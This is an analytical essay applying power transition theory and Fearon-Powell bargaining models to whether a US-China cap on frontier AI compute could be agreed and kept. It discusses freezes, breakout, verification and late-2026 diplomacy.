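# Power transition theory and whether an AI cap could bind both a leading and a rising state

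## The problem of agreeing a limit while one side is ahead

An AI cap is an agreement between states to limit how powerful an AI system anyone under their control may build. Suppose the United States and China were considering one today, with no end date. American companies are ahead, so if both governments signed and complied, the American lead would last as long as the agreement, and China would give up its chance to close it. If they signed the same agreement in five years, and China had caught up by then, it would keep the two countries at parity. So the United States has reason to want a lasting cap early, and China has reason to stall, or to sign and cheat.

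International relations scholars have studied situations like this for decades, mostly in terms of armies and economies. Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, concerns the period when a rising state approaches and overtakes the dominant one. In related work on bargaining, James Fearon and Robert Powell built the best-known models of why states fail to reach deals that both would prefer to fighting.

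A hypothetical example shows why the leader has more reason to sign than the rising state. Suppose influence over world affairs is split 65 to 35 in the leader's favour today and, without a cap, would be split 50–50 in five years. Let *p* be the probability that uncapped development ends by then in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. A leader that signs a lasting cap today keeps 65. If it waits, it can expect 50 × (1 − *p*), which is always less than 65. The rising state keeps 35 by signing and can expect 50 × (1 − *p*) by waiting, so it does better to sign only if *p* is above 30 percent. The two governments could therefore agree that *p* is 20 percent and still disagree about whether to sign.

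There is a deal to be had even so. At 20 percent, waiting is worth 40 to each side, or 80 in all, against 100 under a cap. A cap that somehow gave the rising state 45 and the leader 55 would leave both better off than waiting. But the extra ten has to come from somewhere, perhaps as chips, trade or access to the leader's models, and the leader would have to go on paying after its rival had stopped building. (The example ignores what each side gets in the meantime, and the chance of a war before the five years are up.)

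This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer over conflict fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nobody can prevent that. Here, either side could be the one to break it. The leader might stop paying once its rival has fallen permanently behind, and a rival that kept growing might abandon the deal once it was strong enough to get better terms.

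The *leader* is the state ahead in frontier AI when a cap is negotiated, which in late 2026 means the United States. The *riser* is the state that would gain relative power without a cap, usually assumed to be China. A *declining state* is one that expects to lose relative power, however strong it is now. A leader need not be declining. If its lead is growing, it has no need to lock in today's gap, so the argument for signing early does not apply to it. It also lacks the motive for a preventive attack, meaning force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

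### What a cap would limit

Frontier training produces the most capable AI models of the day by running enormous quantities of data through thousands of specialised chips. Running a finished model for its users is called inference. Both need computing power, or compute, which consists of chips, data centres and electricity. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

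Compute is the usual object of a cap because inspectors can count frontier chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. A better algorithm is harder to control because it can be emailed across a border. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses these facts to draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

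The method's weakness is that capability does not depend on compute alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could reach a capability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP. Their draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms, which they concede is controversial. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call the threshold at which a given control stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They expect enforcement to get harder as more actors become able to violate an agreement.

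*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a regime based on the same draft, would leave people free to run existing models, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, inspectors would have to find and watch even small clusters, and containment might be prohibitively difficult. A rising state that waits for better terms may therefore find that a cap can no longer be enforced.

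### A freeze, or room to catch up

How much a cap favours the leader depends on where the limit is set. A freeze holds both sides at their present relative positions. The draft from Scher and colleagues is close to a freeze. It would let both countries keep using their existing models and chips, but would ban new training above a threshold lower than the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. The country with the better models would keep them, and the other could not catch up by training a bigger one.

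A cap set above the level either side has reached would let the rising state catch up, because the leader would reach the cap first and have to stop. Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is closer to this arrangement. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause only in 2035, when their systems match top human experts, and restart in 2040.

A leader that stops at a cap may keep its head start for longer than the initial gap suggests. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a follower that starts six months behind and found that it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower slows down because much of its progress, 81 percent at the outset, comes from adopting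 methods developed at the frontier, and fewer of these remain to adopt as the gap narrows. Gan's inputs come from an illustrative scenario, so the doubling matters less than the mechanism behind it. A rising state would close the last part of the gap slowly if it depended heavily on the leader's discoveries, but not if it had strong research of its own.

A freeze may also become easier to break over time. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during a mutual pause, which shortens the time a breakout would take. A breakout means leaving the cap, openly or in secret, and building forbidden capability before others can respond. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six months two years in, although neither side has built a better AI model. Both countries gain from restraint in Gan's model, but each is still tempted to advance secretly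 while the other holds still. A cap on training that doesn't limit how many chips a state may hold would therefore freeze capability while letting states build up the means to break out.

### Where diplomacy stands

As of late November 2026, the United States and China have no binding cap on AI, and neither government has announced that it is negotiating one. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI, or "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent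 said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) noted that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (TechRadar) added that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Press coverage of the summit leaves it unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session. The two presidents expect to meet again in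 December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Meanwhile, the United States limits Chinese compute without China's consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such controls reduce Washington's need for an agreement on a cap, but they also give it something to offer in return for one.

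Pressure for a limit has come more from the companies than from either government. In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and wrote that each company "and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,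 and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published his own essay on pacing in September. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter understated the danger. As a basis for a cap between states, the letter also has a gap, because it treats competitive pressure as the same for every country when a government that is ahead has quite different reasons to sign from one that is behind.

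The White House responded to the companies' worries with a much milder measure, a one-page accord that Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Each firm commits to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with no penalties or enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." China is not a party to the accord, and none of the four measures limits compute or the pace of development.

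Washington does not seem to be hurrying to lock in its advantage. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said on the day of the accord, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and in Shenzhen he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". One explanation is that Washington does not think it is declining. Bessent said after the summit that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". In the made-up example above, a leader that expected to hold 80 in five years, rather than 50, would also prefer to wait unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 19 percent. Chinese commentators and state media, by contrast, held before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. Public boasting is poor evidence of what officials privately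 expect. But if each government does expect its position to improve, neither has much reason to sign a lasting limit now, and the obstacle is then a disagreement about the future as well as a commitment problem.

There are roughly four views on how to handle this problem. The first, in the tradition of Organski, is that a clear gap between the strongest state and the next keeps the peace, so a cap that preserves the gap serves both. Sceptics reply that no cap would bind, because whichever side came to regret it would leave. A third group accepts the sceptics' logic but argues that a cap can avoid this problem by stopping the shift in power that makes the promises worthless. A fourth would have the leader secure its advantage without any agreement. These groups disagree about facts as much as about theory: whether rising powers have ever accepted limits that kept them behind, how large the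 shift in power would be and which side it would favour, whether each side could verify the other's compliance, and whether a leader can credibly promise not to exploit its position.

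## The case that preserving the gap keeps the peace

Under Organski's theory, a cap that preserved the American lead in AI would benefit China too, because it would keep both countries out of the period when they are most likely to fight.

Organski set out the theory in his textbook *World Politics*, and he and Kugler tested it statistically in *The War Ledger* (1980). They picture world politics as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top, a few great powers just below it and all other states below them. The dominant state and its supporters built the existing order and take most of the benefits. States that become powerful later find those benefits already allocated, and the states at the top rarely give up more than a small part of them. A rising state may then want a different order, and as it grows it gains the means to fight for one. War is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger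 becomes as powerful as the dominant state.

In this account, a state moves up the pyramid mainly through its own development. Organski and Kugler trace national power to population, economic productivity and a government's ability to gather and use resources. Countries develop at different times, so a populous latecomer can overtake a smaller state that industrialised first, and outsiders can do little to stop it. Organski named China as a state that could possibly reach the top when it was still a poor country.

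Organski and Kugler think the weaker side is the likely aggressor, and that near-equality encourages it because it can finally hope to win. While the gap is wide, the challenger would lose a war, and the dominant state gets most of what it wants without one. Adherents of the much older balance-of-power theory instead expect equal strength to deter war, because neither side can count on winning, and they expect the stronger side to attack once strength becomes unequal. They also assume that a state can't do much to increase its own strength, so it looks for allies or tries to break up its rival's alliances. A balance-of-power theorist would therefore let China catch up before an AI cap took effect, while Organski's followers have reason to want the cap earlier.

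### The historical tests

To test their theory, Organski and Kugler compared the strongest states over periods of roughly 20 years between 1860 and 1975, measuring power by national product. They counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger one's power. Among the leading contenders, war broke out in five of the ten cases in which one state overtook another, and in none of the cases without an overtaking. That fits the claim that a preserved gap keeps the peace, though half the overtakings were peaceful. The numbers are also small, and because Organski and Kugler counted pairs of states, a single world war can account for more than one of the five cases.

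Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, raised serious objections to this procedure. They tested all the great powers, rather than only the dominant state and its closest rivals, and still found that overtaking helped to predict war. In *Power Transitions and Critical Points as Predictors of Great Power War*, Houweling and Siccama (1991) accepted a large qualification from the political scientist Charles Doran, that overtaking does not make two states more likely to fight each other unless at least one of them is also near a "critical point", where the trend in its relative power changes. They added that Doran had redated several of these points, and that the new dates strengthened the link between critical points and war. If Doran is right, a gap that closes slowly and predictably may be fairly safe, and the danger is an abrupt change in a country's prospects,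 which a breakthrough in AI could cause.

The best-known figures come from Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017), which popularised a simpler version of the idea as the "Thucydides Trap". (Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.) Allison lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counts 12 wars. These counts do not imply a 75 percent chance of war between the United States and China. Allison's criterion is looser than near-parity. He includes the war between the United States and Japan, whose economy was a fraction of the American one in 1941, and counts the Cold War as a peaceful case, although the Soviet Union never overtook the United States. His list also probably contains too many wars, because historians pay less attention to rivalries that faded away.

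Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) criticizes both Allison's cases and his reading of Thucydides. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) collects six reviews of the book. One reviewer, Jack Levy, calls it the most thorough critique of Allison so far. Two others, both from the power transition school, object to Chan's treating Allison and Organski together, and come close to accusing Allison of repackaging Organski's theory. Chan argues that scholars using power transition theory draw arbitrary lines between parity and dominance, and between "status quo" and "revisionist" states. He also fears that officials who expect a transition to be dangerous will act in ways that make it dangerous.

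The evidence is hard to apply to the present for two reasons. Xinru Ma and David Kang point out in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024) that nearly all the cases are European and date from after the 1820s. Almost all the wars also came before nuclear weapons. Organski and Kugler argued that nuclear arsenals had not changed the structure of power underlying international politics. Few people in Washington or Beijing would plan on that basis, and if nuclear weapons do deter war between great powers, parity is less dangerous than it was in 1914.

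### Who attacks

Organski thought the challenger starts the war, but a state that is gaining on its rival will have better odds later, so it's hard to see why it would attack before it has caught up. Organski originally expected it to attack then, but the data he later gathered with Kugler put the wars after the overtaking. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) reviewed four decades of this research and judged that it had generally made progress, except in explaining when these wars start, who starts them and what drives them.

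The declining state has a better reason to hurry. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), considered preventive war the most attractive response for a dominant power in decline, because it removes the source of the problem. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) analyses the motive as a fear of having to fight or bargain later from a weaker position. Dale Copeland goes further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that major wars typically begin with a state that is militarily dominant but expects a deep decline. The First World War can be made to fit either account. Organski saw Germany as the challenger to a dominant Britain, while Copeland argues that Germany had the strongest army in Europe and attacked because Russia was growing stronger.

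Yet declining states often don't attack. Russia lost ground to Germany in the 1870s and 1880s and did not go to war over it. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, which examines twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945, argues that whether a declining state attacks depends on its military strategy. It is likely to fight if it plans for a quick war of manoeuvre, and to let the shift happen if it expects a war of attrition. This is worrying for AI if sabotage of data centres looks quick and easy. Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) is more reassuring about the present leader, the United States. Schweller found that declining authoritarian states have favoured preventive war against a challenger, but that no democracy had ever started one. (The United States later justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq on preventive grounds, though Iraq was never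 a rival for its position.) Organski and Kugler themselves found that defeated states made up their losses in under two decades, which suggests that preventive war achieves less than its supporters hope.

The two accounts imply different caps. If the challenger is the likely attacker, the cap has to keep the gap wide. If the danger comes from a leader that fears decline, the cap only has to stop the decline, and the width of the gap matters less. A cap that fixed the United States and China at parity would look dangerous to Organski, but on Copeland's reasoning it could be safe as long as both sides expected parity to last.

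### When a riser should wait

Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), built a model in which both states think ahead. At each moment, the rising state can demand more of whatever the two are disputing, and the declining state can fight or give way. The declining state compares fighting now, at its current odds, with making larger and larger concessions as its odds worsen. Early on, most of its decline lies ahead, so a war to prevent that decline may be worth fighting. A later war would prevent less of it, and after some critical time the declining state will yield to any demand that reflects the balance of power. The rising state knows this, and can either fight now or accept its present share until it can gain concessions without a war.

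*War and Power*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a simple version of the argument in which each side's share of the disputed goods after a war depends, on average, on relative power when the war begins. As an invented example, suppose that the transition takes 20 years, with parity after ten. The rising state would get an average of 40 percent of the goods from a war at the start, 50 percent from a war at parity and 60 percent from a war at the end. Each side's losses from fighting equal the value of controlling all the goods for six months, and both sides are risk-neutral.

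At parity, a declining state that fights can expect half the goods for ten years, which is worth 4.5 years of full control after subtracting the cost of war. If it gives way, its share falls from 50 to 40 percent over the same ten years, which is also worth 4.5 years. Parity is therefore the critical time in this example, and before it the declining state resists. At the start of the transition, the rising state can fight and expect 40 percent for 20 years, which is worth 7.5 years of full control after subtracting the cost of war. If it waits, it keeps its present share for ten years and then collects concessions worth 5.5 years. It should fight at the outset only if its present share is below 20 percent. A rising state that holds 25 percent does better to wait, even though a war would bring it 40 percent on average.

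A rising state's patience therefore depends on how bad the present terms are and how much better the future looks. Kim and Morrow found, across the typical values they tried, that a rising state is more willing to fight when it accepts risk, when it dislikes the status quo, when war would do it little damage, and when it is growing slowly and so has less to wait for. Some of the model's other results are fragile. In Kim and Morrow's version, a declining state that dislikes risk generally holds out longer. *War and Power* uses another, equally plausible formula for the declining state's preferences and finds the opposite over much of the range.

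Nothing special happens at parity in this model. A predictable shift should have the same effect on a riser's demands whether it takes the riser to 70, 100 or 130 percent of the declining state's power. Kim and Morrow also doubt that grievances can pile up until they cause a great war. A riser will press its demands as it gains strength, and its rival should grant many of them. States do not start wars that they expect to be long and bloody, and past great wars began when other powers joined smaller wars, such as Austria's war on Serbia in 1914. Kim and Morrow therefore see power transitions as causes of small wars, some of which spread. They also found that any measure of a state's power has to include its allies. This matters for the AI gap because the United States relies on allies such as Japan and the Netherlands for the machines that make advanced chips.

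### Satisfaction

Organski's theory uses satisfaction to explain why half the overtakings passed peacefully. A riser that accepts the existing order has little reason to fight the state at the top. The usual example is the United States, which overtook Britain without a war and broadly accepted the order Britain had built. But this explanation is only useful if scholars can tell beforehand which risers are satisfied. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who built a rival model of power shifts, complain in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that power transition theorists have not settled how dissatisfaction arises or how to measure it. Even J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in DiCicco and colleagues, concedes that the measurement problem remains open.

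Woosang Kim has measured a state's satisfaction by how closely its alliances match those of the dominant state. Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner have measured it by looking for unusually fast military build-ups. Neither method works well for China. It has only one formal defence ally, North Korea, so its alliances are weak evidence of its satisfaction, and a fast build-up might reflect fear of the United States as easily as a wish to replace the American-led order.

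Experts who look at China's conduct more broadly also disagree. In *The Most Dangerous Game*, Miller (2024) wrote that "on issue after issue" Beijing seemed to be rejecting that order. Four years earlier, Chan found the evidence that China wanted to overturn the status quo inconclusive, and thought the United States under Donald Trump was the more revisionist of the two. He recommended that Washington accommodate China's rise, including by reducing its support for Taiwan. That is a far larger concession than anyone has proposed offering for an AI agreement, and it shows how much "satisfying" China could involve.

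### What the theory recommends for a cap

A freeze would keep China from reaching parity in AI and relieve the United States of any fear of being overtaken there. But it would also make China's second place official. Organski's late risers resent an order that others designed before they were strong enough to have a say, and a freeze that Washington proposed while it was ahead would be a clear example of such an order. So the theory supports both capping early to preserve the gap and the opposite policy, which is to let the riser catch up or give it enough of the benefits that it no longer objects to its position.

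Kim and Morrow's model illustrates this tension, although they did not use it to study a freeze. In the earlier example of the riser with 25 percent, suppose an agreement at the start of the 20 years permanently stops the shift in power. The declining state no longer has a reason to fight early, because its odds will not get worse. But the riser no longer gains by waiting. It can now expect five years' worth of full control from peace and 7.5 from war, so it would need at least 37.5 percent to prefer the freeze. Without a freeze, 20 percent was enough to keep it waiting. A freeze therefore has to give the riser better terms than it has today. The leader can offer them, because it would rather settle for what a war would bring on average than suffer the losses of fighting one.

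The answer depends on how much the rising state would lose in a war. If its losses equaled the value of eight years of full control, it would accept any terms rather than fight. Losses in a war between two nuclear powers could be far higher, so a resentful China would be unlikely to respond to a freeze with war. It would have less dangerous options, such as secret training runs or stockpiling chips for a breakout. Even if a freeze prevented a war, it might give China a stronger motive to cheat.

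Whether to preserve the gap or satisfy the rising state depends partly on how long the gap can last. If inspectors could maintain it for decades, the leader could tolerate considerable resentment. If it would close within a few years because algorithms improve or the follower keeps adding chips (as in Gan's model of a mutual pause), China would reach parity with a new grievance, the combination Organski feared most. A freeze on AI would also leave the rest of the Chinese economy free to grow. By Organski and Kugler's measures, China could keep closing the overall gap through productivity alone, unless AI becomes the main source of productivity.

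Whether a dissatisfied rising state would accept a lower ceiling also depends on what it wants. If China objects mainly to the terms of the American-led order, then chips, trade and access to American models might persuade it to agree. If it objects to second place as such, no concessions of that kind will be enough, and the United States will have to choose between accepting parity and enforcing a gap against China's wishes. American chip controls already impose such a gap over Beijing's objections, but a government could object to a limit imposed by a rival and still sign a similar one that came with compensation and a say in the rules. The nearest precedents are arms limitation treaties, some of which set a lower limit for a rising power than for the leader.

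## The case that no cap would bind

Compensation and a say in the rules might persuade China to sign a cap, but sceptics doubt that any terms could keep it in force. No court or police force can make the two governments comply, so each will do so only as long as it wants to, and a shift in power changes what it wants. The sceptics claim that a cap can fail even between honest governments that understand each other perfectly and would both be better off if it held.

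The argument goes back to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose a leader has a 70 percent chance of winning a war against a riser, the winner would take everything in dispute, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of it by fighting. The leader can then expect a war to yield 60 percent of what is in dispute, and the riser 20 percent. Any peaceful division that gives the leader between 60 and 80 percent, and the riser the rest, is better for both than fighting. The 20 percent they save by settling is the bargaining surplus, and the puzzle is why states sometimes fail to agree on how to share it.

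Fearon gave two main answers. One is private information, meaning that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival doesn't, and has reason to bluff about them. Inspections, hotlines and shared test results can reduce that danger. The other is the commitment problem, which can remain when there is nothing left to find out. Better information can even make war more likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made growing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became increasingly confident that they were not willing to satisfy the kind of opponent they faced.

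### Why a rising state can't buy peace

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable in every period, for ever. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war decides the division from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is *p*₁ in the first period and a higher *p*₂ from the second period on. Both states value a benefit one period from now at *δ* times the same benefit today, where *δ* (the discount factor) is between 0 and 1. One unit in every period is therefore worth 1/(1 − *δ*) in total. A war causes the declining state a one-time loss of *c*.

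Solving the model starts with the second period, when the riser has reached its full strength. If the declining state fights then, it can expect (1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *δ*) − *c*. The riser demands as much as it can without making war the better choice for the declining state, which is a share of *p*₂ + *c*(1 − *δ*). This share equals the riser's chance of winning plus everything the declining state saves by not fighting.

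The declining state can see this coming in the first period. The most that the riser can do to buy it off is to demand nothing at all for one period. The declining state would then hold everything for a period and live with the worse terms afterwards, which is worth

1 + *δ*(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *δ*) − *δc*.

If it attacks at once, while its odds are still good, it can expect

(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *δ*) − *c*.

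Attacking is worth more than accepting whenever

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

The left side grows with the size of the coming shift in power, and the right side grows with the cost of war. If the shift is large enough relative to the cost, even the riser's greatest possible concession today will not prevent an attack. The riser would promise to ask for less later, since it doesn't want a war while it is weak, but both states know it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong.

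The declining state in this model fears that it will have to accept a worse peace later, not that its rival will invade. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. The declining state also has its own commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms. If it could, the rising state would gain no leverage from its growth, and the declining state would have no reason to attack in the first period. An American promise never to renegotiate a cap would have the same weakness, because by the time China asked for better terms, refusing might be worse for the United States than agreeing.

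### An example with numbers

Suppose, as an invented example, that the rising state has 0.3 of the power now and 0.6 from the next period onwards, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The two states divide benefits according to their relative power. If the discounted total of present and future benefits is 1, the first period accounts for 0.1 and all later periods for 0.9.

A leader that attacks now locks in 0.7, minus the cost of attacking. If it holds back and the riser concedes everything in the first period, the leader gets 0.1 in that period and 40 percent of the remaining 0.9, for a total of 0.46. It therefore prefers to attack if the cost is below 0.24. The left side of Fearon's inequality gives the same figure, 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24.

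Fearon's own assumptions would make the leader much readier to attack. He measures the cost of war against one period's benefits rather than against the total, which affects only the arithmetic. The important difference is that his riser makes all the demands and keeps all the savings from later peace. After the shift, the leader would get 0.4 minus whatever a war would cost it, so a leader with a lot to lose from war would also do badly in peacetime bargaining. With these numbers it would attack at any cost below 0.6. (Fearon's inequality taken literally gives a higher figure still, because it ignores the fact that the riser can't demand more than everything there is.)

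### How fast is too fast

Powell showed that the same mechanism applies far beyond this model. In the situation he describes, two actors are dividing a stream of benefits while power shifts over time. Neither can bind itself to a future division, and either can use force to lock in an expected share, but force destroys some of the benefits. Powell finds this situation in studies of coups and civil wars as well as wars between states.

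Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the riser and its rival could each secure by force today, *M*₁′ what the riser could secure by force in the next period, and *B* the value of all the benefits from today onwards. To prevent an attack, the riser must offer its rival at least *M*₂. It can hand over everything in the current period. For later periods, it can credibly offer only what would be left after taking *M*₁′ for itself, because a promise to accept less than it could seize would not be believable. That offer falls short of *M*₂ whenever

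*δM*₁′ − *M*₁ > *B* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂).

The left side measures how much the riser's position improves in one period, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. Bargaining fails when power shifts too fast for the surplus to compensate.

Suppose that in the example above each side would lose 0.1 in a war. Today the leader could secure 0.6 and the riser 0.2, so the surplus is 0.2. In the next period the riser could secure 0.5, which is worth 0.45 today. That improvement of 0.25 is larger than the surplus, so no settlement the riser could offer would prevent the attack.

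If the leader expected to keep all the savings from later peace, the two states could settle as long as war cost each of them at least about 0.13. If it expected each side to keep its own savings, it would attack at any cost below 0.24, and if it expected the riser to keep everything, as Fearon assumed, at any cost below 0.6. Between about 0.13 and 0.6, then, whether the leader attacks depends on how it expects the riser to bargain later, which is hard to predict for any government, especially one that has just gained a powerful new technology.

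Powell also gives a simpler version for very patient states. If a war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything at stake and the riser's chance of winning is about to increase by *Δ*, bargaining fails when *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*. For a shift of 30 percentage points, bargaining fails only if war would destroy less than about 23 percent of the total. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because *Δ* can't exceed 1. A nuclear war between the United States and China could easily destroy that much. The preventive argument is therefore weak for all-out war between them, and much stronger for something less destructive, such as the sabotage of data centres.

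The leader would lose less from sabotage than from war, but it would also gain less. Fearon and Powell assume that force settles the division for good, but a state can rebuild a wrecked data centre. In the example, stopping the shift permanently is worth 0.27 to the leader, while delaying it by three periods is worth only about 0.07. A leader that expected its rival to recover would use sabotage only if it would lose very little and escalation was unlikely, and it might have to repeat the attack.

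### Slow shifts

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, but Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist for long enough. This is because the declining state considers its whole expected decline.

Suppose the periods in the example are shorter, so that the discount factor is 0.99, and the riser's share of power increases from 0.3 to 0.6 in ten equal steps. War still costs each side 0.1. Each step improves the riser's position by less than 0.03, far below the surplus of 0.2 from avoiding war, so comparing one period with the next shows no danger of war. But even if the riser gave the leader everything for ten periods, and then the best terms it could credibly promise, the leader would value this at about 0.55, less than the 0.6 it would get by attacking at the outset.

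Krainin also found that a shift in power can lead to war only after a delay, so a few quiet years do not prove that the shift is harmless. This finding connects Fearon's argument to the long transitions that interested Organski. It also counts against the hope, encouraged by Doran's work on critical points, that a slow and predictable shift will be fairly safe. A cap could therefore fail without a dramatic breach. If a riser adds a few more chips each year than the leader expected, no single addition may be worth a confrontation, but the leader may still decide to act before the additions mount up.

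### When each side would sign

The same numbers show how much timing matters to each state. With no cap and no attack, the riser gets 30 percent of the first period and 60 percent of the rest, which is worth 0.57. A permanent freeze at today's shares would give it 0.3. The leader gets 0.43 without a freeze and 0.7 with one. An early freeze is therefore worth 0.27 to the leader, and the riser loses exactly that amount. (Unlike the earlier 65–35 example, this one leaves out the risk of a shared catastrophe.)

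The leader can't solve this by paying the riser. To make the riser as well off as it would be if it waited, the leader would have to hand over 0.27, its entire gain from the freeze. A payment can leave both sides better off only if the freeze spares them some loss, such as the damage of a war or a shared risk of disaster.

Without such a saving, the riser signs only if the leader can credibly threaten to attack. Suppose the leader's losses from attacking would be 0.1. An attack would then be worth 0.6 to the leader, compared with 0.43 if it let the shift happen, so the threat is credible. The riser would get 0.3 minus its own losses if attacked, but the full 0.3 if it agreed to a freeze, so it signs. If the leader's losses would instead be 0.3, an attack would be worth only 0.4 to it, less than the 0.43 from allowing the shift. The riser knows the leader won't attack, so it refuses to sign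 and waits for its 0.57.

Whether a rising state signs early may thus depend more on how easily the leader could attack it than on the wording of the treaty. A leader that wants an early freeze has reason to make attacks look easy, for instance by developing better cyberweapons. A rising state that wants to wait has reason to bury its data centres or spread them out. Both can do this while appearing to negotiate in good faith.

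### Why a threatened riser would defect

A riser that signs under threat has decided only that a freeze is better than an attack. It would still prefer growth to a freeze, by the same 0.27 as before it signed. If the cost of attacking later increased from 0.1 to 0.3, the riser could safely wait, and it would leave the cap. This might happen because the riser had hardened its facilities, because a crisis elsewhere was occupying the leader's forces, or because the leader's voters had elected a government that wanted to avoid confrontation. A limit on compute alone would prevent none of these, so the leader would have to keep its threat credible for as long as it wanted the cap to last.

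The riser could also cheat in secret. Suppose the leader would attack if it discovered the cheating before the riser's power had grown, and the riser would lose 0.1 in the attack. The riser gets 0.2 if the leader finds out in time and 0.57 if it doesn't, compared with 0.3 for complying. It does better to cheat unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above 73 percent. If an attack would leave the riser with nothing, that threshold falls to 47 percent. A harsher punishment can therefore make up for weaker inspection, but only if the leader would carry it out. Harsh punishments also tend to be damaging for the state that inflicts them.

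Compensation brings another problem if what the leader offers makes its rival stronger. Fearon gives the example of territory, where a mountain range or an island may be worth having mainly because it helps its owner win the next dispute. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the advantage to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Advanced chips are an obvious way to compensate China for accepting a freeze, but China would also need them for a breakout.

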